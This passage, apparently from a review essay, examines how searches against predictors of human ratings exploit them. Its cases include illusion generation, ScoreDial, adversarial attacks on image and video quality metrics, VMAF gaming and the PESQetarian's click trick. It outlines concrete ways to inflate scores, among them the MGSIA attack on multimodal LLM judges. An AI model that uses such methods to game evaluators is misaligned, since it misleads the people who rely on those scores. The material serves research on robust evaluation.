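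It is also unclear which part of the score failed. PredNet may predict motion that people don't see, or the formula may give its predictions the wrong weight. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right, and that they have no justification for three of the four conditions behind the formula. They also note that the model and human vision do not fully overlap, which is a serious problem for the claim of a shared mechanism. PredNet predicts motion whether or not the conditions hold, while people seem to see it only when they do.

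The colour images are the closest to exploiting stimuli, because their fitness was high and their median rating matched the control's. Their ratings were also split, like those discussed earlier, since a minority did see them move. The researchers have published the ratings, so anyone could check whether the same people reported motion in both colour images.

### Brightness illusions from a generator

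A similar method had more success with a simpler illusion, in which a grey square looks lighter on a dark background than an identical square does on a light one. In *On the synthesis of visual illusions using deep generative models*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator to produce backgrounds that would make two identical grey squares look different.

The program scored an image by running it through a vision model, then subtracting the average brightness of the left square in the model's output from that of the right square. The researchers tried ODOG, a classical model of brightness perception that scientists had tuned to match human responses, and RestoreNet, a small neural network trained to remove blur and noise from pictures. Neither model had been trained on the kind of ratings the experiment would collect.

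The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The training loss combined this realism goal with the illusion score:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{realism}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{illusion}}$$

With a large $\alpha$, the backgrounds looked like the textures in the training set, but people saw no illusion. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.001$ as a compromise.

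Ten observers then viewed 100 images chosen at random from those the score had classed as illusions. For each image, they said whether the left or the right square looked lighter, or that they saw no difference. *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives the more precise figures. Observers saw the intended illusion in 69.5% of trials, no difference in 22.8% and the opposite illusion in 7.7%. When they saw a difference, it was in the predicted direction 90% of the time. This result is more convincing than one from a forced choice would be, because observers could report no difference.

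ODOG did slightly better than RestoreNet, at 71.2% against 67.8%. The researchers had balanced illusion and realism by hand for each model, so the gap does not show which model is closer to human vision. The confidence intervals reflect variation among the ten observers but not among the images.

When the researchers removed the realism goal, an untrained generator optimised only for the illusion score soon produced the same image every time, with one square on a dark area and the other on a light one. This is the textbook version of the illusion, and it works very well on people. Searching harder made the images monotonous but strengthened the effect, whereas over-optimisation would have weakened it. Many of the failures among the 100 test images may therefore come from the compromise with realism, since the image that scored highest was a real illusion.

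A different task was to make one of two identical striped patches appear to have more contrast. The method worked for stripes at 0° and 90° but failed for stripes at 45°. The generator again produced the kind of background that the score rewards, but the effect was too weak for people to see. The researchers judged the contrast results by looking at examples, and their test with ten observers covered only brightness.

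### Images made to a requested rating

Tang, Ishii and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing experiment in *ScoreDial*, because they trained their predictors on ratings and then had people judge the results. They search for a requested rating instead of the highest one. For example, a user might ask for a bar of soap that people would rate 0.7 for translucency on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers used existing ratings of four properties: how slip-resistant tyre treads look (118 images), how visually complex rooms are (100), how much people want to eat various foods (479) and how translucent soap looks (150). They used an existing vision network to turn each image into a list of features, then fitted a linear model to predict the ratings from those features. On held-out images, the predictions explained between 61% (rooms) and 91% (soap) of the variation in ratings. The soap figure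 may be too high, because different photographs of the same bar could appear in both the training and test data.

ScoreDial controls an image generator in two ways. In the first, which the researchers call target conditioning, they train the generator on many images that the predictor has rated, so that it learns what images rated 0.3 or 0.7 look like. The second is applied while the generator turns noise into a picture over 30 steps. During most of these steps, the predictor scores an estimate of the finished image, and a gradient step moves the image towards the requested rating. The gradient step shrinks as the score approaches that rating.

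The researchers compared ScoreDial with other ways of steering the same generator by the same predictor. MPGD-flow takes one gradient step at each stage, and UG-flow computes the gradient through the generator itself. A third method writes the requested number into the prompt. To check the results, the researchers fitted a second predictor, the auditor, to the same ratings using a different vision network. No search used the auditor. They measured how much its score changed when the requested number rose from 0.1 to 0.9. They also showed people two rows of five images, one row from ScoreDial and one from another method. The requested number rose along each row, and the researchers asked which row showed the clearer increase in the property.

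| Method | Average miss on the predictor: tyres, soap | Change in the auditor's score: tyres, soap | People who chose ScoreDial's row instead: tyres, soap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt | 0.267, 0.260 | −0.01, 0.03 | 98%, 98% |
| MPGD-flow | 0.003, 0.013 | −0.02, 0.08 | 95%, 97% |
| UG-flow | 0.179, 0.182 | 0.10, 0.31 | 85%, 86% |
| ScoreDial without target conditioning | 0.015, 0.009 | 0.04, 0.11 | not tested |
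| ScoreDial | 0.013, 0.007 | 0.29, 0.45 | – |

(The last column gives shares of judgements, as each person judged many pairs of rows.)

On tyres, MPGD-flow came closer to the requested scores than ScoreDial did. Yet its images hardly changed according to the auditor's measure, and observers overwhelmingly saw the clearer progression in ScoreDial's row. MPGD-flow had apparently moved the predicted rating from 0.1 to 0.9 without making the tyres look much more slip-resistant. This is strong evidence of exploitation, but not quite proof by the definition used here, because nobody rated the MPGD-flow images on the original scale. The observers also could not call a pair of rows equal.

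UG-flow failed more visibly. As the researchers strengthened the guidance, its predicted ratings kept getting closer to the request, but at strengths of 100 and above the images of all four subjects turned into hard-edged blocks of colour. The researchers therefore used a weaker setting in the comparison, although the predicted ratings alone would have led them to choose a setting that produced the blocks.

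To test ScoreDial itself, 15 people rated 40 images of tyres, and 15 rated 40 images of soap, without knowing the requested values. The Spearman correlation between the average ratings and the requested values was 0.83 for tyres and 0.86 for soap. The highest possible correlation is about 0.98, because eight images shared each requested value but could have different average ratings. Nobody tested the room or food images on people in this way.

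These correlations show that people's ratings rose with the requested value, but not that people rated a bar of soap 0.9 when 0.9 was requested. When the request changed by 0.8, the auditor's score changed by only 0.29 for tyres and 0.45 for soap. Predictors fitted to few ratings tend to predict values close to the average, so the auditor may underestimate the real change, but the images may also have changed less than requested.

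### Why the results differ

The success rates of the three studies are not comparable because observers answered different questions. In the brightness test, an observer who saw the slightest difference in the right direction counted as a success. EIGen's observers rated the strength of the motion, and the study scored each rating relative to the strongest illusion that observer had seen.

Comparisons within ScoreDial are more useful. MPGD-flow and ScoreDial shared a predictor, a base generator, prompts and random seeds, so the difference must come from how each one searched and how the researchers had prepared the generator. Removing target conditioning cut the auditor's change by more than half for all four properties, while the predicted ratings stayed accurate. This is probably because a conditioned generator starts with an image that already looks roughly right, so the gradient has little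 to correct. Without conditioning, the gradient has to produce the whole change in the score, and the easiest way to do that may be to alter the image in ways people don't notice.

Setting targets between 0.1 and 0.9 probably also helps, because it keeps the search within the range of ratings the predictor was trained on. But it cannot be enough on its own, since MPGD-flow was run with the same targets.

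The brightness study had a different advantage. Its score measured almost exactly what the observers judged (which square looked lighter), and scientists had already tested the vision models on illusions of this kind. The models were therefore known to match people's judgements on the most extreme image. EIGen, by contrast, had to connect amusement-park video to abstract rings, and then to ratings of motion through an improvised formula, and either link could fail separately.

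EIGen's colour images did worse than its greyscale ones, and none of this explains why. The predicted motion in both colour images was radial, so the fairest comparison is with the greyscale radial images, which also did worse than the rotating ones. With two images of each kind, the difference could partly be luck.

### Selection by a model and by people

A general-purpose model that has not been trained on ratings can also replace the observer. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) used a genetic algorithm to evolve animats, simulated soft robots made of up to 49 blocks. A vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) compared two animats at a time, using four snapshots of each, and chose the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". The program accepted a choice only if the model made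 it again after the two sets of snapshots swapped positions.

Nine students then did the same task, each for one word and one population. They started from the same animats and pairings as the model and made 30 choices in each of 20 generations. In the first generation, where the choices could be compared directly, the model and the students agreed on 43.3% of choices for "adorably", 62.2% for "weirdly" and 55.6% for "solemnly", compared with the 50% expected by chance.

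Each figure is based on 90 choices by only three people. For "weirdly", the three students' rates were 77%, 43% and 67%, so even the best average could depend heavily on one student. No two students judged the same population for the same word, so the study doesn't show how often people would agree with one another or how much agreement to expect.

The animats evolved by the students and the model were more alike than these figures suggest. Under "weirdly", both ended with bodies that spread wide or split open. Under "solemnly", both favoured nearly square bodies that hardly moved, although the model's were often hollow and the students preferred solid ones. The difference was larger for "adorably". Students picked shapes that reminded them of animals or faces, while "fluidity" was the most common reason in the model's output, and its runs sometimes ended with bouncing blobs. A small bias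 in the same direction, repeated over many generations, can lead to similar results even when individual choices often differ.

To check that evolution had worked, the researchers used the model to compare animats from the first and last generations. The model's output favoured the later ones for every word. This shows that the search had raised the model's score, but a search that exploited the model would also raise it. A test for exploitation would have people make the same comparison on the animats that the model had selected.

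The students found the task interesting but tiring, and most called the repeated comparisons a burden. They felt the animats fitted the word better as the session went on, although nobody had told them the animats were evolving.

### Predicting one artist's ratings

*Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (McCormack and Lomas, 2020) used ratings from a single judge, so there was no disagreement between observers to average out. Lomas, a computer artist, had made 1,774 images and rated them from 0 to 10. Each image shows a form that grows from one simulated cell under the control of 12 numbers. McCormack and Lomas retrained an existing vision network on 1,421 of the images and tested it on the other 353, where its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.716 points.

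That is accurate for a matter of taste, but slightly flattering because 14% of the collection was empty images, which were always rated 0 and so were easy to predict. If these made up the same share of the test set and the network got them all right, its error on the rest would be about 0.77. When Lomas sorted 100 images into categories a second time, he matched his earlier choices 97% of the time, but the paper reports no such check for his ratings, so it is hard to know how much better any predictor could do.

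Predicting the rating from the 12 numbers, before growing the form, would save a lot of computing time. It was much less accurate, with an error of 1.88, because a small change in the numbers can produce a very different form. The researchers call 1.88 a clear improvement on their older method, whose "mean square error" they give as 2.78. If 2.78 is a mean square, its root is 1.67 and the older method was more accurate, so the label is probably a mistake.

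They also correlated Lomas's ratings with simple measures of the images. The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with a measure of complexity based on how poorly an image compresses. This measure looks usable as a predictor for images of this kind, but a search over all possible images would quickly exploit it, because random static hardly compresses at all. The risk is smaller within Lomas's system, since the 12 numbers can only produce grown forms.

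Lomas's software uses the predictions to map the 12-dimensional space, so that he can look for promising regions and then judge the forms himself. McCormack and Lomas suggest that the predictor could also serve as the fitness function in an ordinary genetic algorithm, but they did not report new ratings of images found that way. In the first version of the work, *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning* (2020), they say that more testing is needed to see how productive the approach is in practice. Such a test would be easy to arrange, since the predictor, the generator and Lomas, the original judge, are all available. He would only need to rate the winning images from such a search blind.

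## Quality scores for images, video and speech

Engineers use predicted quality ratings to choose between video codecs, tune noise-removal software and rank entrants in competitions. They call these predictors quality metrics.

### Scores with and without an original

A **full-reference** score compares a stimulus with its original, for example a compressed film with the studio's master copy. A **no-reference** score uses the stimulus alone, so it is the only option for stimuli such as phone photographs, which have no perfect version for comparison.

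The simplest full-reference score in wide use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images and 255 is the highest value a pixel can have. SSIM, another formula built by hand, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. LPIPS compares features from a neural network, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Most modern no-reference scores come from networks trained on ratings.

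Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, note that changing any pixel of a perfect copy lowers its PSNR. An unconstrained search that maximises PSNR therefore ends at the original, which is what the engineer wants. A no-reference score is computed without the original, so the image that maximises it can be anything, including speckle.

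A full-reference score loses this protection if it ignores or rewards some differences from the original. Antsiferova and colleagues report that image-processing tools optimised for LPIPS tend to brighten pictures. They also cite a 2023 study by Ghildyal and Liu, which concluded that learned full-reference scores are more accurate than traditional ones but easier to attack. In *BiRQA* (2026), attacks that changed pixels by at most 10 steps out of 255 weakened the rank correlation with human ratings for all three learned full-reference scores tested, including LPIPS.

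### Raising a score within a limit

An attack on a quality score usually starts from an ordinary image $x$ and looks for a similar image $x'$ with a higher score:

$$\max_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

$D$ measures the distance between the two images, most often as the largest change to any pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the problem approximately in one step:

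$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla f(x)\big)$$

Each pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever raises $f$. Iterative versions take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time.

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If changing any one of them by one step out of 255 moves $f$ by only a millionth of a rating point, FGSM with a limit of four steps raises $f$ by 268,203 × 4 × 0.000001, or about 1.07 points, because it moves every value in the direction that increases $f$. Random noise of the same size typically changes $f$ by about 0.002, because the effects mostly cancel. Testing a predictor on randomly noisy images is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave under attack.

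### What counts as proof

An attack succeeds only if $f$ rises and observers see no improvement. If a program sharpens a blurred photograph and viewers agree that it looks better, the higher score is correct, so the program has not exploited $f$.

Researchers often rely on the distance limit instead of a viewing test, assuming that a small change cannot affect quality much. But a change of eight steps per pixel might be ugly noise or a slight brightening that viewers like, and the limit allows both. The right limit also varies between images, because noise that is invisible in foliage can be obvious against a clear sky. More elaborate distance models don't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that two images at the same modelled distance from an original can differ drastically in quality. They add that a search tends to change each image as much as a fixed limit allows, so a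 limit that is slightly too loose can visibly damage many images.

An attack that causes visible damage can still succeed. If observers rate $x'$ below $x$ while the predictor rates it above, that is even stronger evidence against the predictor than a change people can't see. But an attacker who wants to avoid detection needs an invisible change.

Zhang and colleagues identified such changes with the viewing test described earlier. They ran the attack with four models for $D$, ranging from the largest pixel change to LPIPS and a similar learned model. They asked observers whether two images looked identical rather than whether one looked worse, because it is hard to say whether faint noise further harms a badly blurred picture. Images that look identical have the same $r$, so the experiment needs no rating scale. But observers who say "identical" whenever they are in doubt will accept changes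 they would detect in a forced choice.

An image that fooled one of Zhang and colleagues' four quality models generally did not fool the others. A second model can therefore catch some exploits of the first, if the attacker hasn't also searched against the second model. *SEGA* (2025) presents an attack designed to transfer between models. It uses an ensemble of models to attack one whose weights the attacker does not have.

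Some methods for restoring damaged photographs search for a picture that fits the damaged one and that a no-reference score rates as natural. Zhang and colleagues argue that a score must withstand their attack before anyone can rely on it for this purpose, because restoration allows the search much larger changes than their attack does.

### Fifteen no-reference metrics under attack

In their 2023 comparison, Antsiferova and colleagues ran nine attacks on 15 no-reference metrics, more of each than any earlier study they list. Four were FGSM and iterative variants of it. Three others computed a single noise pattern that works on any image. The remaining two were designed to make the changes harder to see. One concentrated them in textured areas, and the other, borrowed from maximum differentiation, raised the score while holding the mean squared error fixed.

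To compare metrics with different scales, the researchers first rescaled each one so that its scores before the attacks ran from 0 to 1, and then adjusted for differences in the shape of the scales. Their main measure was the average gain over $n$ images:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( f(x'_i) - f(x_i) \big)$$

They also computed a robustness score, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible change in a metric's score to the actual change, averaged over images. A value of 1 means roughly that the attack moved the metric's score by a tenth of what was possible. A third measure, energy distance, describes how far the whole distribution of metric scores shifted. The table gives it for I-FGSM, the basic iterative attack.

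| Metric | Average gain, all attacks | Robustness score, all attacks | Shift under I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| MetaIQA | 0.241 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.279 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| VSFA | 0.899 | 0.66 | 2.05 |
| FPR | 2.591 | −0.23 | 3.34 |

All 15 metrics were vulnerable. FPR was by far the most vulnerable, and its scores rose on average by over two and a half times their previous range. The researchers name MANIQA, MetaIQA, NIMA, RankIQA and MDTVSFA as the safest to use.

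MANIQA's first place overstates its robustness, because universal patterns usually lowered its score, and these falls offset rises from other attacks in the average gain. Under I-FGSM, an iterative attack, it came twelfth of the 15. Attackers can often run iterative attacks, since competitions usually publish the metrics they use. Someone who wants to cheat will choose the attack that works best, so the worst case matters more than the average. By that standard CLIP-IQA was the most robust, because none of the nine attacks shifted its scores by more than 0.84.

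The study involved no observers. The researchers estimated visible damage with SSIM, PSNR and mean squared error, chosen because these formulas are harder to fool than learned metrics. Noise from such attacks is unlikely to improve a picture, so the researchers are probably right that the attacked metrics are vulnerable. But the results can't show how much of the gain in score an attacker could get before viewers noticed the damage.

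The comparison has continued as an open benchmark at Moscow State University (MSU). According to MSU (2023), the benchmark now covers more than 40 metrics. The organisers added 23 in September 2024, including its first full-reference metrics. The benchmark still uses nine attacks.

### A fast attack on video

Cheating is harder with video for two reasons. Competitions may also rank entrants by speed, which rules out attacks that take hundreds of steps per frame, and viewers see flicker if the noise changes from frame to frame. *IOI* (Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2024) presents an attack designed around these constraints.

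It begins with a single FGSM step, which gives a noisy frame $x^p$. It then separates both frames into coarse content $L$ and fine detail $H$, and combines them:

$$x' = L(x) + w\,H(x^p) + (1 - w)\,H(x)$$

The coarse content always comes from the original. The weight $w$ is close to 1 in busy areas, where people rarely notice noise, and 0 in smooth ones such as sky. The attack processes about eight frames per second on one graphics card.

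To compare IOI with eight earlier methods, the researchers allowed each a single step and adjusted its strength until all of them raised the score by about the same amount. They then asked people which results looked better. The viewing test used 12 three-second videos, altered to raise their scores on PaQ-2-PiQ, a no-reference metric, by an average of 15.3% of its range. This was about twice the gain in the still-image tests, because the researchers wanted viewers to be able to see the differences. Each participant compared 12 pairs, including two check pairs with an obvious answer, and could reply "Can't choose". After excluding 200 people who failed the checks, the researchers had 8,220 answers from 685 people.

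The Bradley–Terry scores calculated from the answers were 2.97 ± 0.16 for IOI, 2.16 for the next best method and 0.19 for an attack with a universal pattern. If these are on the usual logarithmic scale, people who expressed a preference would have chosen IOI's videos over the runner-up's about 69% of the time and over those with the universal pattern about 94% of the time.

These scores show that IOI did less visible damage than the other attacks for the same gain. They don't include a score for the untouched videos, so they don't establish whether the attack is invisible, as its name suggests. Comparing the attacks after a single step also favours IOI. With 20 steps, most of the other methods that adapt to each frame gave nearly equivalent results.

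After ordinary video compression, 12.2 percentage points of the original 14.6-point gain remained. That is still useful to a cheat, since teams sometimes compete over a difference of 0.1%, according to the researchers. But the attack requires access to the metric's weights, and it transferred poorly between models.

### Newer scorers and newer pictures

Most of these attacks add faint noise to a finished picture, whereas modern restoration software can invent detail such as hair, brickwork or leaves. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) reports that MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA often give very high scores to restored images that people judge less favourably. MANIQA and CLIP-IQA did well by different measures in the 2023 comparison, so resistance to added noise seems to offer little protection against convincing but wrong detail.

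Engineers can run into the same problem without intending to cheat. *UniRes* (2025), which presents a system for restoring photographs with several kinds of damage, tried a grid of settings and kept the result with the highest MUSIQ score. The paper acknowledges that this result was sometimes not the best-looking one. This is a mild form of the same error, but it isn't exploitation as defined here, because the chosen picture may still look good.

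General-purpose multimodal models now also give quality scores. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* covers three kinds of judge, which use the probability of the answer "Yes" to one question, combine the answers to many small questions, or ask for a rating. An attacker usually doesn't know the questions in advance, so the paper's attack, MGSIA, alters an image to make a model tend to answer "Yes" to simple questions about what the picture contains. It also pushes the model's internal representation of the image towards those of high-scoring images. The researchers report that the attack inflated scores more than adapted versions of older attacks did, and worked across all three kinds of judge.

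"Quality" in those tests largely meant how well a picture matched a text, so they are weak evidence about ratings of blur or noise. A literature search found no published attack on multimodal models trained on quality ratings, such as Q-Align. There is no obvious reason to expect these models to be immune, but how vulnerable they are is unknown.

### How a codec gains VMAF points

Netflix developed VMAF to predict how viewers would rate compressed films and television programmes. This full-reference score combines several simpler measures using a regression model fitted to mean opinion scores. Many companies now use it to compare codecs. Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains how a codec can raise its VMAF score by sharpening the picture or increasing the contrast before compression.

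One of VMAF's components, visual information fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of the original's detail reaches the viewer. It treats the processed picture as the original's detail multiplied by a gain $g$, plus some noise. At a single place in the picture, the measure is

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2 S}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_N^2}\right)}{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{S}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}$$

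where $S$ is the strength of the original's detail, $\sigma_V^2$ is the noise added by processing and $\sigma_N^2$ is noise in human vision. Compression blurs detail, so $g$ is below 1 and VIF is too. If someone multiplies the whole image by 1.5, then $g = 1.5$ and $\sigma_V^2 = 0$. With $S$ at 15 times $\sigma_N^2$, VIF is then 5.12 / 4, or 1.28. According to this measure, the altered picture conveys more of the original than the original does.

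Another component, the detail loss metric, normally doesn't count any detail strength beyond the original's. But where the balance between horizontal and vertical detail has barely changed, it treats the extra strength as contrast enhancement and counts it in full.

VMAF therefore gives enhanced video higher scores partly by design, and viewers can like a moderate amount of enhancement. But the score keeps rising when the enhancement is overdone. Li computed scores for the first frame of a well-known test video, without VMAF's usual cap of 100. The last column gives scores from a variant called VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain").

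| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with ordinary settings | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with VMAF tuning | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The compressed frames come from libaom, an open-source encoder for the AV1 video format. Google had added a mode that processes the picture to raise its VMAF score. At the same quality setting, this mode scores almost ten points higher than ordinary compression on VMAF and almost six points lower on NEG. The memo reports no viewing test of the two frames and no file sizes, so it doesn't show which one people would prefer or which is compressed more efficiently.

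NEG limits $g$ to 1 and puts a similar limit on the detail loss metric. On two sets of rated videos with compression and scaling faults, its scores correlated with viewers' ratings as well as the original version's did. Li presents this as evidence that the change does no harm. But the two versions' scores for the equalised frame differ by 65 points, a gap that doesn't show up in the tests on rated videos.

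NEG lowers scores even for enhancement that viewers would like. Li recommends it for comparing how well codecs compress video, but not for every use. Antsiferova and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found ways of preprocessing video to exploit NEG as well.

Netflix announced a new version of VMAF in June 2026, in *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026). According to a third-party summary, thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, the new version now turns NEG on by default to preserve the film's creative intent. It also detects banding, the visible steps that compression can leave in smooth gradients.

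Codec developers who exploit a metric seldom publish the fact, so it is hard to establish how much they have gained this way. Antsiferova and colleagues point to a 2021 comparison in which the codecs with the highest VMAF scores differed from those viewers rated highest. Exploitation could explain the difference, but so could ordinary prediction errors.

### The PESQetarian

PESQ is the usual full-reference score for speech. The ITU adopted it in 2001 as a standard for telephone quality. PESQ makes the clean and processed recordings equally loud, aligns them in time, passes both through a model of human hearing, adds up the differences and converts the total to a mean opinion score. Engineers designed these steps and fitted the result to listeners' ratings, so PESQ is not a trained network. The ITU has since replaced it with POLQA, but researchers who build speech enhancement systems, which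 remove noise from recordings, still mostly report PESQ.

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, set out to exploit it. They trained the same neural network, with about 30 million parameters, towards different goals. One version minimised the mean squared error between its output and the clean recording. Another, the PESQetarian, maximised PESQ. Because PESQ itself has no usable gradient, the researchers trained against a slightly modified copy that does, and then kept the version of the network with the best real PESQ on validation data.

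The recordings came from VoiceBank-DEMAND, a public collection of speech mixed with noise, and the test set used kinds of noise that were absent from the training data. As a check, the researchers computed several other scores. SI-SDR measures the ratio of wanted signal to distortion in decibels. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings without a reference recording. ESTOI estimates how intelligible the speech is, and the word error rate is the share of words that an automatic speech recogniser gets wrong.

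| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | DNSMOS | ESTOI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, unprocessed | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 2.69 | 0.79 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 3.13 | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 2.06 | 0.84 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have been state of the art on that metric alone. But its output scored lower on both POLQA and DNSMOS than the noisy recordings it was supposed to clean. Its SI-SDR of −19.8 dB means the distortion had about 95 times the power of the wanted signal.

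Ten audio experts then rated ten randomly chosen test recordings from 0 to 100. For each recording, they heard the clean speech, the noisy speech and the output of three systems, unlabelled and in random order. They rated the squared-error system best of the three. They rated the PESQetarian worst of all, below the noisy speech, although its PESQ was almost two points higher. The likely reason is a high-pitched artefact that the PESQetarian adds. The panel was small, and experts may object to such sounds more than most listeners do, but the other quality scores are consistent with the panel's ratings.

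The third system in the listening test was trained to maximise PESQ and minimise SI-SDR, which pushed it towards badly distorted speech with high PESQ scores. It learnt to put an enormous click at the start of each recording. Its PESQ was the second highest of all, although the click made the rest of the recording inaudible at normal volume. Before the test, the researchers had to remove the clicks by cutting the first half-second and the lowest frequencies from every file. Listeners still rated the result below the noisy speech.

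The researchers traced the trick to the step that makes the recordings equally loud. PESQ measures loudness partly by summing the squares of all the samples. A four-second recording might have 64,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05, so that their squares add up to 160. A single sample of 666 adds 443,556 to that. PESQ then turns the whole recording down by a factor of about 50, noise included, so it greatly underestimates the differences from the clean speech. It doesn't detect the click because it analyses sound in short windows that fade in from zero, and the click is the first sample, which is multiplied by zero.

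Exploiting this loophole doesn't require a neural network. Replacing the first sample of each noisy file with 666, and changing nothing else, raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024. The trick violates the ITU's recommendation that recordings start and end with at least half a second of silence.

A more robust estimate of loudness stops the click from working, and the repaired score still correlates at 0.973 with ordinary PESQ. But the PESQetarian doesn't use the click, so the repair doesn't prevent its exploit. The researchers did not identify which part of PESQ fails to penalise the high-pitched artefacts. They also warn that what a network learns to exploit depends on the balance of its goals and on its random starting weights, so another training run might find a different exploit or none.

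In a final experiment they dropped the network and adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings directly, for 25,000 steps each, to maximise the modified PESQ. The search could in principle have recovered the clean speech, which gets a perfect score. But although real PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73, and informal listening revealed distortion and louder noise. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually began to fall while modified PESQ was still improving, so the search had started to exploit the small differences between the two. A full-reference score offers little protection if the search can reach a high score more easily through distortions the score misses than by restoring the original.

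### Learned speech scores and intelligibility

DNSMOS scores were consistent with the listeners' judgement of the PESQetarian, which nobody had optimised for DNSMOS. DNSMOS therefore works as an independent check on a search against PESQ. But de Oliveira and colleagues cite another study from the same period that found similar failures with no-reference scores such as DNSMOS. A laboratory that trains a system on DNSMOS would need a different check, preferably listeners.

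Intelligibility is separate from quality, because speech can sound unpleasant and still be easy to understand. The PESQetarian raised ESTOI, which predicts intelligibility, from 0.79 for the noisy recordings to 0.84. The speech recogniser's error rate barely moved, from 8.3% to 8.5%, which is no real change given how much error rates varied between recordings. For the system with the click, ESTOI fell only to 0.72, while the recogniser's error rate rose to 60.4%. The click may have caused recognition errors in a way that would not affect a person listening to a repaired file. De Oliveira and colleagues did not test intelligibility with human listeners.

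## Aesthetic and preference scores for generated images

Unlike a compressed film, a generated image has no original to compare it with. Developers of image generators therefore rely on predictors of other judgments, such as how beautiful people would find an image or which of two images they would choose. Separate scores measure whether an image matches its prompt.

### Beauty, fit and preference

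Most of these scores build on CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Matching images and texts should get embeddings that point in similar directions.

The LAION Aesthetic Predictor V2 adds a very small model to CLIP, whose weights stay fixed, to convert an image's embedding into a beauty score, nominally from 1 to 10. According to Pereira Neto and colleagues, it was trained on image ratings from public collections and from volunteers. *Predict to Skip* (2026) describes an aesthetic score of this kind as a linear model fitted to AVA, a public collection of images with aesthetic ratings. LAION, a group that publishes open training data, designed the predictor to pick attractive images out of huge web collections, which is a much milder search than optimising an image against the predictor.

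In the simplest version, as *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives it, the score is a linear function of the image's embedding $z(x)$, scaled to length 1:

$$f_{\text{beauty}}(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b = \|w\| \cos\theta + b$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the embedding and a fixed direction $w$. The formula does not include the prompt, so the highest-scoring embedding direction is the same whether the user asked for a cat or a yield sign. An attractive image of a sunset can score high for either prompt.

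CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. It is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding $z(x)$ and the prompt's embedding $t$, which equals $t \cdot z(x)$ if both have length 1. It is not fitted to human ratings. Some papers multiply it by 100, so 0.278 in one paper and 27.8 in another are the same result. Its value also depends on the wording and length of the prompt.

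Genetic algorithms often use a weighted sum of the two. If both use the same version of CLIP and the aesthetic model is linear, the sum (leaving out the constant) is

$$\alpha\, w \cdot z(x) + \beta\, t \cdot z(x) = (\alpha w + \beta t) \cdot z(x)$$

The sum of an aesthetic score and CLIPScore is still a linear score with a single best direction, which lies between the direction that maximizes the aesthetic score and the direction of the prompt's embedding. Adding CLIPScore therefore keeps the search closer to the prompt, but it doesn't protect against faults that leave CLIP's image embedding unchanged. If a hand with six fingers gets nearly the same embedding as a normal hand, the extra finger will barely change either score.

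Preference scores combine an image's beauty and its fit to the prompt in one number. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices among generated images. PickScore's training data comes from Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset of users' preferences. ImageReward is based on BLIP, another image-text model, and is fine-tuned on experts' comparisons. Some newer predictors are built on multimodal language models.

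Only differences between preference scores have a definite meaning. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the forced-choice model described earlier, with $\Delta$ as the difference between the two images' scores. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the paper's value for images without added noise, an image that scores 0.1 higher than the other has a 76% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 0.3 higher has a 98% chance. Adding 5 to every score would not change these probabilities. The scale also has no upper limit, so a search can push an image's score far above that of any image in the training votes.

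Liu and colleagues tested how often several predictors gave the higher score to the image people preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the collections of votes published with HPSv2 and HPSv3. The last row shows Liu and colleagues' own predictor.

| Predictor | Correct on HPDv2 | Correct on HPDv3 | Average over four test sets |
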